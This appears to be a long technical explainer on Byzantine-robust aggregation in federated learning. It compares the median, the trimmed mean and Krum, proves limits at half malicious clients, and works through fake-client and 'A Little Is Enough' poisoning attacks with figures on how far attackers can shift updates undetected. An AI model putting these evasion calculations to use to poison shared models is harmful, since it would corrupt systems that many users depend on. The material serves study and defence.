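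Clipping also fails the criterion, although it limits each attacker's influence. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows this for centred clipping, a variant that clips each update's distance from a reference point. If all honest clients send 0, their updates have no spread, so the criterion allows no error. But if all attackers send $\tau/2$, which is short enough to avoid clipping, the output is $f\tau/(2n)$ instead of 0.

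No rule can achieve $\kappa = 0$ when some clients may be attackers. Suppose that 90 of 100 clients send 0, the other ten send 1, and $f = 10$. The 90 might be the honest ones, and they agree completely, so the rule has to return 0. But the ten that sent 1 might be honest too, with ten attackers among those that sent 0. The honest average would then be 1/9, so returning 0 would be wrong. The same argument for general $n$ and $f$ shows that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n - 2f)$ for every rule, which is 0.125 here.

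The table gives the values of $\kappa$ for 100 clients that follow from the proofs in *Fixing by Mixing*. The median row also applies to the geometric median.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $f = 10$ | $f = 30$ | $f = 49$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.1 | 12.3 | 2,601 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f} \cdot \frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 0.84 | 7.9 | 3,749 |
| Krum | $6\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.8 | 10.5 | 153 |
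| Minimum for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.125 | 0.75 | 24.5 |

With few attackers, the trimmed mean has the best guarantee of the three. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it order-optimal, meaning within a constant factor of the minimum. This description is fair while $f$ stays well below half the number of clients, but the factor rises from 6.75 with ten attackers to 153 with 49.

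Some published versions of the criterion differ in how model size affects the bound. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses plain distances instead of squared ones, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median grows with $\sqrt{d}$. In the squared version, $\kappa$ does not depend on $d$, but the variance on the right-hand side is summed over all parameters, so a large model can still have a large error.

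*Fixing by Mixing* also shows that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$. $G^2$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ, so the $4\kappa G^2$ that remains depends on both the rule and the data.

### What is now proven about Multi-Krum

The last column of the table lists two different values of $\kappa$ for the same rule. A trimmed mean that cuts 49 of 100 values at each end averages the two middle ones, so it is the median. Both values of $\kappa$ are valid, because a rule that satisfies the criterion for one $\kappa$ satisfies it for every larger one. The published values for two rules may therefore differ only because one proof is tighter than the other.

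Bareilles and colleagues address this by defining $\kappa^*$ as the smallest value that works:

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup_{u_1, \dots, u_n,\; H} \; \frac{\lVert F(u_1, \dots, u_n) - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2}$$

This is the worst ratio over all possible updates and honest groups, excluding groups whose updates are identical. They call it "an" optimal notion because someone might want more from a rule than closeness to the honest average.

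Their paper, from February 2026, contains what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense. It covers the simpler version, which scores the updates only once:

$$\kappa^*_m \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\, \min\left( (\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\; \left( \frac{\sqrt{n-2f} + \sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{f}{m} \right)^2 \right)$$

For 100 clients and ten attackers, this gives 6.56 for plain Krum, slightly better than the old 6.75, and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with $m = n - f = 90$. Multi-Krum's guarantee improves on Krum's only from $m = 39$, so averaging 20 or 30 updates gives no better worst-case guarantee than using one.

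Bareilles and colleagues also construct cases in which the rules do badly, showing that $\kappa^*$ is at least 1.20 for Krum and at least 0.5 for Multi-Krum. In the Multi-Krum case, ten honest clients send −1, 80 honest clients send 0, and ten attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers are a little closer to the 80 than the honest clients at −1 are, so the server drops those ten honest clients and keeps all the attackers. The honest average is −0.11, but the output is +0.11.

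The true $\kappa^*$ therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum and between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum. Multi-Krum has the stronger guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so the paper does not prove that its worst case is better here. Finding the exact values for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median remains an open problem.

### Why no rule works once half the clients are malicious

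All the formulas for $\kappa$ divide by $n - 2f$, which reaches zero when half the clients are malicious. This threshold limits what any server can learn from the updates, and the proof needs only one parameter.

Let half the clients send 0 and the other half send some number $A$. There are two possibilities:

1. The clients that sent 0 are honest, and the right answer is 0.
2. The clients that sent $A$ are honest, and the right answer is $A$.

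The server receives the same values from the same clients in both cases, so the rule returns the same result $z$. Its error is $|z|$ in the first case and $|A - z|$ in the second. These errors add up to at least $|A|$, so at least one of them is $|A|/2$ or more. The attackers can make $A$ as large as they like, so the error is unbounded.

The honest clients agree perfectly in both cases, so IID data and unlimited examples would not help. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the average errors still add up to at least $|A|$. Records of earlier rounds don't help if both groups have always behaved the same way. If more than half the clients are malicious, the surplus attackers can send the same values in both cases and the argument still holds. The server needs information from outside the updates, such as a small trusted dataset.

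*Fixing by Mixing* credits this limit to Liu, Gupta and Vaidya's *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), which considers only deterministic algorithms. A rule's breakdown point is the share of attackers at which they can move its output arbitrarily far. No rule of this kind can have a breakdown point above one half, and the median and the geometric median reach that maximum.

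An attacker who passes the breakdown point can do unlimited damage but won't necessarily do it. As *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes for the median, the outcome also depends on what the attackers send and how the honest updates are distributed. In the earlier example, if three of five clients are malicious and all send 1.2, the median is 1.2, which does little harm in that round.

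### Guessing the number of attackers wrongly

Even when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the trimmed mean and Krum depend on the operator's guess $\hat{f}$ of the number of Byzantine clients, $f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) worked out the effect of a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

If $\hat{f}$ is too low, there may be no guarantee. They prove that a rule can be robust against $\hat{f}$ attackers but have no finite $\kappa$ against any larger number, and that training with such a rule can diverge. The trimmed mean is their main example. The theorem doesn't show that all rules fail in this way.

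If $\hat{f}$ is too high, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Against $f$ attackers, no rule built for $\hat{f}$ can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

With 100 clients and ten attackers, this minimum is 0.125 if the guess is correct, 0.5 if it is 30 and about 1.2 if it is 49. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum. It averages each update with its nearest neighbours before running Krum. For training, they prove a minimum error proportional to the same fraction times $G^2$, so a high guess does the most harm when honest clients' data differ. In the example behind that proof, the attackers behave exactly like honest clients. The error arises because the rule has to ignore up to $\hat{f}$ clients that disagree with the rest, even when they are honest.

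The median does not require a guess at the number of malicious clients, but it always guards against nearly half, which weakens its guarantee when there are fewer. With 100 clients and no attackers, its $\kappa$ is 0.96 in Chen and colleagues' table, compared with 0.11 for a trimmed mean that cuts ten values at each end.

They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used 16 clients and a trimmed mean that cut $\hat{f}$ values at each end, and the attackers sent random noise. The table gives percentage accuracy for the most even and most uneven of their three ways of dividing the classes among clients.

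| $\hat{f}$ | No attackers, even | No attackers, uneven | Four attackers, even | Four attackers, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

On evenly divided data with four attackers, guessing three attackers instead of four lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while guessing seven lowered it by less than two. Random noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so all four attackers' values should have the same sign for only about one parameter in eight. A single uncut value in each of those parameters was apparently enough to ruin the model. An operator whose clients hold similar data should therefore guess high. Guessing high does more harm when data is unevenly divided, where a guess of seven lowered accuracy by 11 points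 with four attackers and 22 points with none. Random noise is also a crude attack, so the table is weak evidence of how a low guess would fare against attackers who imitate honest clients.

If the server samples clients, the number of attackers changes from round to round, so even a good guess of that number can be wrong in most rounds. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compared a fixed guess of five, the average number of attackers in a round, with a fixed guess of 15, which the number almost never exceeded. The low guess let attackers through in some rounds, and the high one filtered out honest clients in most rounds. The paper proposes estimating the number afresh each round. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) does something similar for a method that attaches confidence levels to predictions, by finding the number of honest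 clients that best explains the data they send. Such estimates depend on malicious clients looking different from honest ones.

### A limit on error is not a promise of a useful model

Robustness alone is easy to achieve. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no attacker can influence but which learns nothing. The criterion with $\kappa$ excludes this server because it requires the output to be near the honest average, but the allowed distance grows with the spread of the honest updates.

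This matters most late in training, when the updates become small but remain noisy. Suppose the four honest updates in the example are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Their spread is the same as before, so the bound on the median's error is still 0.39, but their mean is now only 0.075. The guarantee therefore allows any result from −0.32 to 0.47, including steps in the wrong direction. The median may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

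The theorems also do not rule out a small targeted change. Chen and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks, and the quantities in all these results are averages over the honest clients' data. If one example in 10,000 shows a car with a racing stripe, a model that gets every such car wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the honest data contain no such cars, a backdoor that affects only those cars does not change the honest clients' average loss.

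In a large model, the permitted error is also more than large enough for such a change. Suppose honest updates to the digit-reading network vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter, so their total variance is about 166. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the new limit for Krum allows the output to be up to 33 away from the honest average. The criterion would allow all of that error to be in a single parameter. The median's guarantee limits the error in each parameter to 0.0225, but the attackers may be able to choose the sign of the error in all 1,663,370 parameters.

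## What happens when half of a round is malicious, and how could attackers get there?

Once half the clients are malicious, no rule can guarantee a bounded error, but that proof covers the worst case and does not show what happens in an actual training run. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2021 by running the median and the trimmed mean with increasing numbers of attackers in a round. The poor results with five attackers in ten led them to look for a defence outside the server, and their paper introduced FL-WBC, which is built into the honest clients' training.

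### Tests with up to five attackers among ten clients

The first test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A hundred clients held equal IID shares of the training data, and ten of them took part in each round. In some rounds, which the paper calls adversarial rounds, one to five of the ten clients were malicious.

The attack was the targeted one from the first section, in which malicious clients train on both wrongly labelled images and the honest task. Because this is ordinary training, their updates were nothing like the −50 in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues measured how confidently the global model gave the wrong label. Both rules protected the model much less once five of the ten clients were malicious, and the model kept giving the wrong label in later rounds with no attackers.

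In the main experiments, each round had a 10% chance of being adversarial, and every adversarial round had five malicious and five honest clients. Sun and colleagues counted how many rounds the model took to recover. When the attackers used ten wrongly labelled images, the model counted as recovered once it gave the attackers' labels less often than it made ordinary mistakes.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, IID | Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
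|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut at each end | 7 | 9 | 8 | over 10 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% cut at each end | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean, 40% cut at each end | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Median | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

These recovery times are long compared with the gaps between attacks. If one round in ten is adversarial, a model that needs eight rounds to recover has a 57% chance of being attacked again within that time. The comparison has no row for plain averaging, so it doesn't show whether the robust rules shortened the recovery, or by how much.

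With only one wrongly labelled image, neither rule removed the attack within ten rounds, even when the server discarded the highest 40% and lowest 40% of the values. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the effect of one image needing less room among the model's parameters than that of ten.

### The step from four attackers to five

An example with a single parameter shows why the fifth attacker matters so much. Suppose six honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and four attackers each send 10. The median of the ten values is 1.15, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values, 1.1 and 1.2. This is 0.2 above the honest mean of 0.95. The attackers could not move the median further by sending larger numbers, because both middle values come from honest clients.

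Now suppose that five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and five attackers send 10. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth values, 1.2 and 10, which is 5.6. If the attackers send a million instead, the median is about half a million, and they can make it arbitrarily large by sending larger values.

The table compares the other rules on the same numbers.

| Rule | Four attackers | Five attackers |
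|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest clients only | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Plain mean | 4.57 | 5.5 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 4.38 | 5.53 |
| Trimmed mean, two values cut at each end | 4.03 | 5.55 |
| Trimmed mean, four values cut at each end | 1.15 | 5.6 |
| Median | 1.15 | 5.6 |
| Krum with $f = 3$ | 0.9 or 1.0 | 10 |
| Norm clipping with $\tau = 2$ | 1.37 | 1.5 |

With five attackers, the median and the trimmed mean are no better than plain averaging. The server cuts as many honest values at the bottom as malicious values at the top, so half of the remaining values are still malicious. Krum does worst, because the five identical malicious updates are at distance zero from one another and look like the tightest group. Norm clipping does not fail suddenly at one half, because it limits each attacker's update to a magnitude of 2. But below one half, it gives weaker protection than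 the median. If the four attackers had sent −10, clipping would have given −0.23, a step in the wrong direction, while the median would have been 0.75.

With ten clients, a trimmed mean that cuts 40% at each end averages the fifth and sixth values, which gives the median. The two rules are identical in this case, yet the median recovered one round sooner in all four settings, so the difference must come from something other than the rule as defined. It may be chance, since each recovery time is a single number with no indication of how much it varies between runs. Because the median was faster every time, a difference in the software is also possible. Some programs return the lower of the two middle values instead of their midpoint. Such a program would return 1.2 when five attackers send 10, and −10 when they send −10, so it would block the attack on some parameters and let it through in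 full on others. Whatever the cause, a one-round difference between two rows of that table is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### How often would a random draw produce such a round?

Sun and colleagues decided in advance how many attackers each adversarial round would contain. A server that draws clients at random leaves this to chance. If $B$ of the $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $n$ of them, the probability that exactly $k$ attackers are in the round is

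$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{B}{k}\binom{N-B}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The table applies this to rounds of ten drawn from 100 clients.

| Malicious clients among the 100 | Chance that a round has five or more | Chance of at least one such round in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 30 | 14% | over 99.9% |

With 20 malicious clients, a round contains two of them on average, well within what the median can handle. But over 100 rounds, the server will almost certainly draw at least one in which half or more of the clients are malicious. A rule built to tolerate up to 40% malicious clients in a round is therefore not necessarily safe when 20% of all clients are malicious.

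In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues made only five of the 100 clients malicious but put all five in the same round one time out of ten. Random selection would do this about once in 300,000 rounds. Training on Fashion-MNIST took 500 rounds, so it included about 50 adversarial rounds, whereas with random selection fewer than one training run in 500 would include any. The experiments are good evidence of what happens after such a round, but they provide no evidence that five attackers among 100 clients could bring one about.

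### How large does a round have to be?

Drawing more clients per round makes it less likely that at least half of them are malicious, because the share of attackers in a large round tends to be closer to their share of all clients. If 20% of a very large population is malicious, a round of ten clients has five or more attackers 3.3% of the time, while a round of 50 has 25 or more in about two rounds per million.

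Allouah and colleagues worked out how many clients a server should draw per round. They start from the extreme case where it draws only one, so a malicious client controls any round it is drawn for. If 1% of clients are malicious, the chance of drawing none of them in 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%.

For larger rounds, let $\hat{f}$ be the number of attackers that the rule guards against and $T$ the number of rounds. They prove that, with probability at least $p$, no round contains more than $\hat{f}$ attackers if the server draws all clients or if

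$$n \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D\bigl(\hat{f}/n,\; B/N\bigr)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the tolerated share of a round, $\hat{f}/n$, lies above the attacker share of all clients, $B/N$. If the two are close, the server needs a large round. The formula is awkward to use because $n$ appears on both sides, so they also give a simpler threshold. A suitable $\hat{f}$ below $n/2$ exists whenever

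$$n \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D\bigl(\tfrac12,\; B/N\bigr)} \right\rceil + 2$$

At this size, the rule may have to guard against almost half of the round, so its guarantee is weak. A second threshold is the size at which the remaining error comes within a constant factor of the best possible. Drawing more clients than that can reduce the error by at most a constant factor, which Allouah and colleagues call diminishing returns. The table gives both thresholds for 500 rounds and $p = 0.99$. If a threshold exceeds the number of clients, the server should use all of them.

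| Attacker share of all clients | Clients per round for any guarantee | Clients per round for a near-best error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The number of rounds matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. With a 10% attacker share, training for 1,500 rounds instead of 500 raises the first threshold from 26 to 29.

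Allouah and colleagues also tested this by training a network on handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a cautious minimum of 57, while computing the odds exactly for these 150 clients gives about 30, in line with the experiment. An operator who can estimate the number of malicious clients would do better to compute the odds directly than to use the formula.

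Small rounds weaken the guarantee even when they are large enough to have one. For 15 malicious clients among 150, Allouah and colleagues drew 26 clients per round and set the rule to guard against 11 attackers. Only 10% of all clients were malicious, but the rule had to tolerate 42% of a round. The factor $\kappa$ limits a rule's error relative to the spread of honest updates. Its smallest possible value is 2.75 for a rule that tolerates 11 attackers in 26, compared with 0.125 if all 150 clients took part in every round.

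### Beating the odds through selection and timing

These odds are calculated assuming that the server draws uniformly from all clients and that the number of malicious clients stays constant during training. An attacker who can violate either assumption needs far fewer malicious clients.

A phone can take part only when it is switched on and connected, so the server draws only from the clients available at that moment. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, expect some selected phones to drop out of each round and argue that this affects honest and compromised phones equally. That is reasonable for ordinary phones that an attacker has taken over, but an attacker who runs clients on their own computer can keep them online all the time.

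Suppose that Sun and colleagues' five malicious clients are always available, but only 15 of the 95 honest clients are. If the server draws ten of these 20 clients, it picks all five attackers about once in 62 rounds, compared with once in 300,000 with all 100 clients available. If only nine or ten honest clients are available, all five are drawn in roughly one round in ten, as in the experiments. A server that invites more clients than it needs and keeps the first replies would have a similar problem if the attacker's machines were faster than the honest phones.

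Timing can matter just as much. If an attacker adds 95 fake clients to 95 honest ones for a few rounds, about 63% of those rounds will include at least five fake clients out of ten, yet the fake clients' average share over a long training run would still look small. Genuine devices could also turn malicious together, for example through a compromised app or software library, which Shejwalkar and colleagues mention as a way to hijack a network of phones. A brief attack can be enough for a targeted attacker if the model keeps giving the wrong label afterwards, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

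These calculations show how attackers who control five clients in 100 could make up half of a round. Whether they would depends on how the server selects clients, which the experiments above did not test.

### Fake clients and compromised clients

Attackers can also raise their share by adding fake clients. A fake client is one that the attacker creates, for instance with an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer), whereas a compromised client is a real participant's device that the attacker has taken over. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that one machine can run many emulated phones, and that the attacker fully controls them without having to get past anyone's antivirus software. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) also treats fake clients as the practical threat, and gives the example of a laptop that simulates Android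 phones.

To control a share $s$ of all clients, an attacker needs $s/(1-s)$ fake clients for every genuine one. A 20% share takes 25 fake clients per 100 genuine ones, and a 50% share takes 100. Fake clients are therefore a serious threat to a federation of a few hundred devices that lets anyone join. For a keyboard app with a billion users, a 20% share would take 250 million fake clients.

Fake clients have no genuine training data, so the attacker cannot easily tell what an honest update looks like. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, gets around this by using only the global model, which the server sends to every selected client. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and in each round every fake client sends

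$$u = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

which points from the current global model $w_t$ towards the useless one. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was a million. The direction hardly changes from round to round, so the small shifts that get past the rule add up. Random noise, or the previous round's change with its sign reversed, did much less damage.

Cao and Gong tested this with 1,000 genuine clients. Ten fake clients were enough to reduce a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. On a dataset of shopping records, MPAF cut the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by 32% with 100 fake clients (9% of the total) and by 49% with 250. The server in these tests was given the exact number of fake clients in each round and removed that many values from each end. The results were similar whether the server drew all the clients or only 1% of them.

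Mozaffari and colleagues compared the costs of fake and compromised clients. They assumed an attacker can rent a hijacked device for one dollar, and that one such device in 100 runs the app under attack. The attacker would then have to rent 10,000 devices for $10,000 to get 100 compromised clients, while 100 fake clients would cost $100. They also proposed a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients.

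They tested all three on CIFAR-10 with the median and 25 clients per round. With a 20% attacker share of all clients, the results were:

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Best accuracy of the global model |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. With data from a single real client, the fake clients were nearly as harmful as 200 compromised clients, at about one eightieth of the assumed cost. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions, but the ranking should hold as long as fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones.

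Most of this damage to the median must have come from rounds where the attackers were a clear minority. When 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a round of 25 usually includes about five of them. A malicious majority, 13 or more, occurs only about once in 3,300 rounds. Training lasted 2,000 rounds, so a typical run had one such round or none.

### How many attackers do deployed systems face?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that shares like 20% are unrealistically high for federated learning in production. For phones and similar devices, they put the plausible maximum at 0.01% compromised clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the device. Earlier papers on attacks assumed up to 25%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

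They argue mainly that such an attack would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent hijacked ones, or build a new network of hijacked phones by exploiting a security hole. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and might need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly through stolen logins, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of the clients, but would probably control the server as well, which the usual threat model rules out.

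With so few attackers, a round that is half malicious is practically impossible. At a share of 0.01%, a round of ten would have five or more attackers about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. Even at 1%, untargeted attacks usually lowered accuracy under the robust rules by less than one percentage point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised clients, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple norm clipping is enough for production systems, and that rules that need more computation may be unnecessary.

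They also claim that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic attacker shares, but the evidence is weaker. For handwritten characters with 0.01% of clients compromised, the paper's introduction reports that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, while its results section reports a loss of about two points. The CIFAR-10 experiments normally used 1,000 clients, so 0.01% would be a tenth of a client, which makes that result hard to interpret.

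The accuracy measure also favours averaging. Each result is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruins the model late in training barely affects the result. Cao and Gong object that a single compromised client selected near the end can ruin the model. In the test on handwritten characters, the server drew 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance of drawing one in the last ten rounds is about 5%. An operator could avoid the damage by testing every version of the model and keeping the best one instead of simply deploying the last.

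Averaging is more vulnerable when rounds are larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute its good results to the many rounds in which the server draws no compromised client. They also write that production systems may draw up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a round of that size includes at least one attacker 39% of the time, and one is enough to wreck an average. Norm clipping or a robust rule is therefore worth having even if their estimate of the attacker share is right.

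That estimate assumes that production systems keep fake clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if an attacker can operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning at all. Cao and Gong assume that fake clients can get in, so the two papers mostly disagree about how well servers can verify their clients. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that this varies between systems. They expect large applications such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri to be well protected, and consider applications built on third-party software more exposed.

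The cost of an attack also depends on the size of the federation. At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. In a federation of 1,000 phones, the smallest that Shejwalkar and colleagues count as realistic for consumer devices, a 20% share would cost $5,000. Their cost argument is convincing for very large systems, but it doesn't support a limit of 0.01% for small ones.

Two of the four authors worked at Google Research, so they knew a real system but also had a stake in the answer. Their limits of 0.01% and 0.1% come from earlier publications and discussions among experts. Mozaffari and colleagues' prices are also assumptions. Neither paper measures how many malicious clients a deployed system has.

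Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federations of businesses, such as banks or hospitals, because the members have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. All members usually take part in every round, so the attacker's share doesn't vary by chance. In a federation of ten hospitals, an attacker would have to control five to reach one half, but would then have half of every round, and there would be no more clients to draw.

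## How can a minority of attackers defeat a robust rule?

In Mozaffari and colleagues' tests, attackers who held a fifth of all clients ruined a model trained with the median, even though they were almost never the majority in a round. A robust rule limits the influence of values far from the rest, but it has to accept values in the same range as honest ones. Honest updates always differ somewhat, so a malicious update can deviate from their average by a similar amount without standing out. If all the attackers deviate in the same direction in every round, the small errors add up.

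### How far a minority can move one parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far from the honest average attackers can place a value and still make it the median. It assumes that the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose 12 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value, slightly above $\mu$. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attackers need 14 honest clients whose values happen to be higher still. In sorted order, the server then sees 24 honest values, the 12 malicious ones and 14 more honest ones. The 25th and 26th values are both malicious, and so is the median. Since 14 is 37% of the 38 honest clients, the malicious value can lie at the point that 37% of a normal distribution exceeds, which is $0.34\sigma$ above the mean. In general, with $f$ attackers among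 $n$ clients, the tolerated shift is $z\sigma$, where

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{(n-f) - s}{n-f}, \qquad s = \Bigl\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \Bigr\rfloor - f$$

Here $s$ is the number of honest clients the attackers need on their side, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

The preprint by Baruch and colleagues uses $n$ in place of $n-f$, which gives $36/50$ and a shift of $0.58\sigma$. This shift is too large, because the attackers need 14 of the 38 honest values to lie beyond it, and typically only ten or eleven would. *SoK*, a benchmark study of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses a version that counts only the honest clients, which gives $0.34\sigma$. The same correction lowers the shift in the preprint's own example, with 24 attackers among 50 clients, from $1.75\sigma$ to $1.43\sigma$.

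The table shows how far 12 attackers among 50 clients would move the results of three rules if the honest values were spread evenly over the normal distribution.

| Rule | All 12 send a huge value | All 12 send $\mu + 0.34\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | no limit | $0.08\sigma$ |
| Median | $0.41\sigma$ | $0.34\sigma$ |
| Trimmed mean, 12 values cut at each end | $0.52\sigma$ | $0.16\sigma$ |

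Attackers gain nothing against the median or the trimmed mean by sending values close to the honest ones, because huge values shift the result of both rules farther than modest ones. If 12 of 50 clients send huge values, the trimmed mean removes them but also removes the 12 lowest honest values, so the average of the rest is too high. Staying close to the honest values helps against rules such as Krum, which discard updates far from the others, and against an operator who looks at individual updates. The plain mean resists this hidden attack best, because it averages the 12 malicious values with all 38 honest ones.

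### Why a small shift does so much harm

A third of a standard deviation is less than the noise in a single honest update. But noise changes sign from round to round and partly cancels, while the attackers' shift does not. Over 100 rounds, the ordinary sampling noise of a median of 50 values would add up to about $1.8\sigma$, and a constant shift of $0.34\sigma$ to $34\sigma$. (If clients send a running average of their gradients, known as momentum, they reduce $\sigma$ itself and leave the attackers less room.)

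The honest updates pull the model back more strongly the farther it drifts, so it eventually stops drifting. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the model settles at a distance from the best model that depends on the size of the shift and how sharply the loss curves. This distance is the term in Yin and colleagues' bound that never shrinks. For a neural network, there is no guarantee that the model will be useful where it settles.

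Late in training, once the honest average for a parameter is smaller than $0.34\sigma$, the attackers can reverse its step. As the previous sections showed, the proofs do not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that relies on it, called inner product manipulation.

Baruch and colleagues measured the harm done by shifts of different sizes by making every client shift every parameter and having the server take a plain average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of $0.5\sigma$ and to 20.9% with $1\sigma$. On handwritten digits, the same shifts lowered it from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%. They say the drop is smaller on digits because the task is easier, so the clients' updates soon settle on the right direction and vary less, which makes $\sigma$ smaller.

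### The dimension problem

The same small shift also gets past rules that compare whole updates. The digit-reading network has 1,663,370 parameters. If honest values vary independently in each one with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise adds up across parameters and leaves every honest update far from the average. The squared distance from an honest update to the average is about 166, and between two honest updates it is about 333.

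Suppose an attacker sends the honest average plus $0.34\sigma$ in every parameter. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is about 185, so it is closer to each honest update than any two honest updates are to each other, and Krum selects it. If 12 of 50 clients are attackers and all 12 send the same update, the shift could grow to about $1.4\sigma$ before Krum selected an honest update instead, because the identical copies are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores.

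Krum can also miss a large change to a single parameter, an attack that *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* described in 2018. In the example, an update that is otherwise average could be off by 12.9, or 1,290 standard deviations, in one parameter and still be as close to honest clients' updates as they are to each other. This limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so for a model with 100 parameters it would be ten standard deviations. According to Baruch and colleagues, the 2018 paper concluded that proving convergence is not enough, since the model may converge to something useless.

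Bulyan's second stage blocks a large change to a single parameter, but not a small change to every parameter, because no single value is extreme. The first stage can also increase the attackers' share of the updates. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, Bulyan shortlists 27 updates. If Krum picks all 12 malicious ones, they make up 44% of the shortlist, up from 24% of all updates.

A server could detect this attack from the updates alone by comparing them along the right direction, because all 12 malicious updates deviate the same way. Along that direction, the honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the malicious ones lie 4.3 from the honest average, more than 430 standard deviations away. The earlier estimators whose error does not grow with the number of parameters check for unusual variation in every direction, not just parameter by parameter or by total distance. Zhang and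 colleagues test a rule of this type called DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates that lie farthest out along it.

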